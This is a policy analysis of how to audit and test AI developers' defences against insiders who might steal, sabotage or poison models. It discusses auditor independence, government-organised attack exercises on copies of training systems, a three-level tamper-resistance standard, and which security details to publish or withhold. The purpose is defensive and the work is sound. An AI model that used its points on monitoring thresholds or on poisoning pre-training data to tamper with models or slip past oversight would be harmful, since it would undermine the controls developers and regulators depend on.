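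Self-certification is the cheapest arrangement. Under the SL5 Task Force's draft, a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its most protected areas meet a US government standard for secure facilities. The certifier works for executives who could themselves be insider threats. The task force lists its doubts about both self-certification and private vetting on the draft's *Open Questions* page, and asks organisations with experience of private or government vetting for evidence.

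A private auditor is more independent, but the developer still chooses and pays the firm. The Illinois rule on fees prevents the crudest form of pressure. Preventing a company from looking for a lenient auditor is harder, especially while few firms can do the work. An auditor may also understand model safety but not how to vet people. For example, a firm that can re-run a training segment may not know whether an investigator asked the right questions about someone's foreign contacts.

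The auditor also becomes an insider who knows the developer's access lists, filters and monitoring, and therefore where to attack, and who could sell that knowledge. DLA Piper (2026) notes that auditors in Illinois get access to all the material they need but must follow the developer's security rules. The developer should vet auditors as strictly as its own staff, but it should not be able to use the vetting to exclude an auditor it dislikes. An outside adjudicator could decide whether an auditor passes.

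Governments could license the auditors. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Licensing would make it harder to hire a lenient auditor, provided the government withdraws licences from firms that miss obvious failures.

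It seems best to divide the work between private auditors and governments. Licensed private auditors can do technical checks, such as comparing hashes or re-running a segment, because any competent team can repeat them to check the results. A second auditor can't repeat a judgement about someone's loyalty in the same way, and only governments can see some of the relevant records. So for the few people who can change a model, a government recommendation of the kind NSPM-11 may make available would be worth more than a private certificate. The auditor could then confirm that the recommendation exists and that the developer hasn't given the person access beyond its scope.

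### Testing the controls by attacking them

An audit can confirm that a control exists without showing that it would stop an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want the US government to organise attacks on AI companies that agree to take part. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private security firms would start with different levels of access and try to sabotage or subvert a model.

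Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 military exercise. A team from the National Security Agency used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US infrastructure and military networks, and found the defences inadequate. The exercise contributed to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

The programme would begin with one or two volunteer developers and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year it could become compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. The private firms would attack copies of the training systems, because corrupting a real run could waste millions of dollars. They would begin with every advantage, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and lose some of these advantages in each round. This would show how much protection a developer needs to stop them reliably.

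Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to test attacks on pre-training data in this way, because post-training might remove the poison. Exercises on copies also can't show whether staff would notice an attack on an ordinary working day. Even so, an attempt to corrupt a model is a better test of a developer's controls than a review of its paperwork.

They also want NIST to write voluntary standards that cover tampering as well as theft, with three levels corresponding to RAND's SL3 to SL5.

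| Level | Attackers it should resist | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | 10 people, up to $1 million |
| 2 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

Such a standard would let auditors measure a developer against something other than its own promises. Although the standard would be voluntary, SB 53 could give it some legal force. The law already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks, and then to comply with those frameworks. A company that wrote the NIST standard into its framework would therefore have to follow it or risk a fine, while one that left it out would have to do so publicly.

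### How much to disclose

Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of these attacks and share only anonymised lessons among the companies. For routine reports, Delaney and colleagues want developers to describe their defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, separate from what they publish about misbehaving models. A disloyal employee could use details of the access criteria, monitoring and vetting to plan an attack. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of break-in tests.

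But secrecy protects weak controls as well as strong ones. Customers can't compare developers, and researchers can't point out mistakes. Delaney and colleagues accept that how useful reports are depends on how well the regulator can assess them, and an understaffed office may file the annex without understanding it. To make this less likely, they want developers to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out.

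Publishing some details is also less dangerous to security than publishing others. An engineer already knows how many approvals a dataset change needs, so they would learn nothing from seeing the number published. A foreign intelligence service would learn a little more, but it would still have to compromise the approvers. The thresholds for using the internet's root key work even though IANA publishes them.

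A developer could therefore publish the controls that still work when an attacker knows about them. These include the number of approvals it requires, how often it rescreens staff, its longest delay in revoking access and how much of post-training an independent team repeats. It should withhold anything that depends on surprise, such as the planted samples and the thresholds that trigger an alert. The number of people at each access level should go in the confidential annex, since a spy could learn from a very small number how few people they need to study.

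The annex needs protection too, as the theft of the US government's personnel files showed. California already exempts developers' reports on the internal use of their models from public records requests, and requires the state office that receives them to limit access to staff who need it. Developers could submit an annex on insiders the same way, with counts and procedures but no names.
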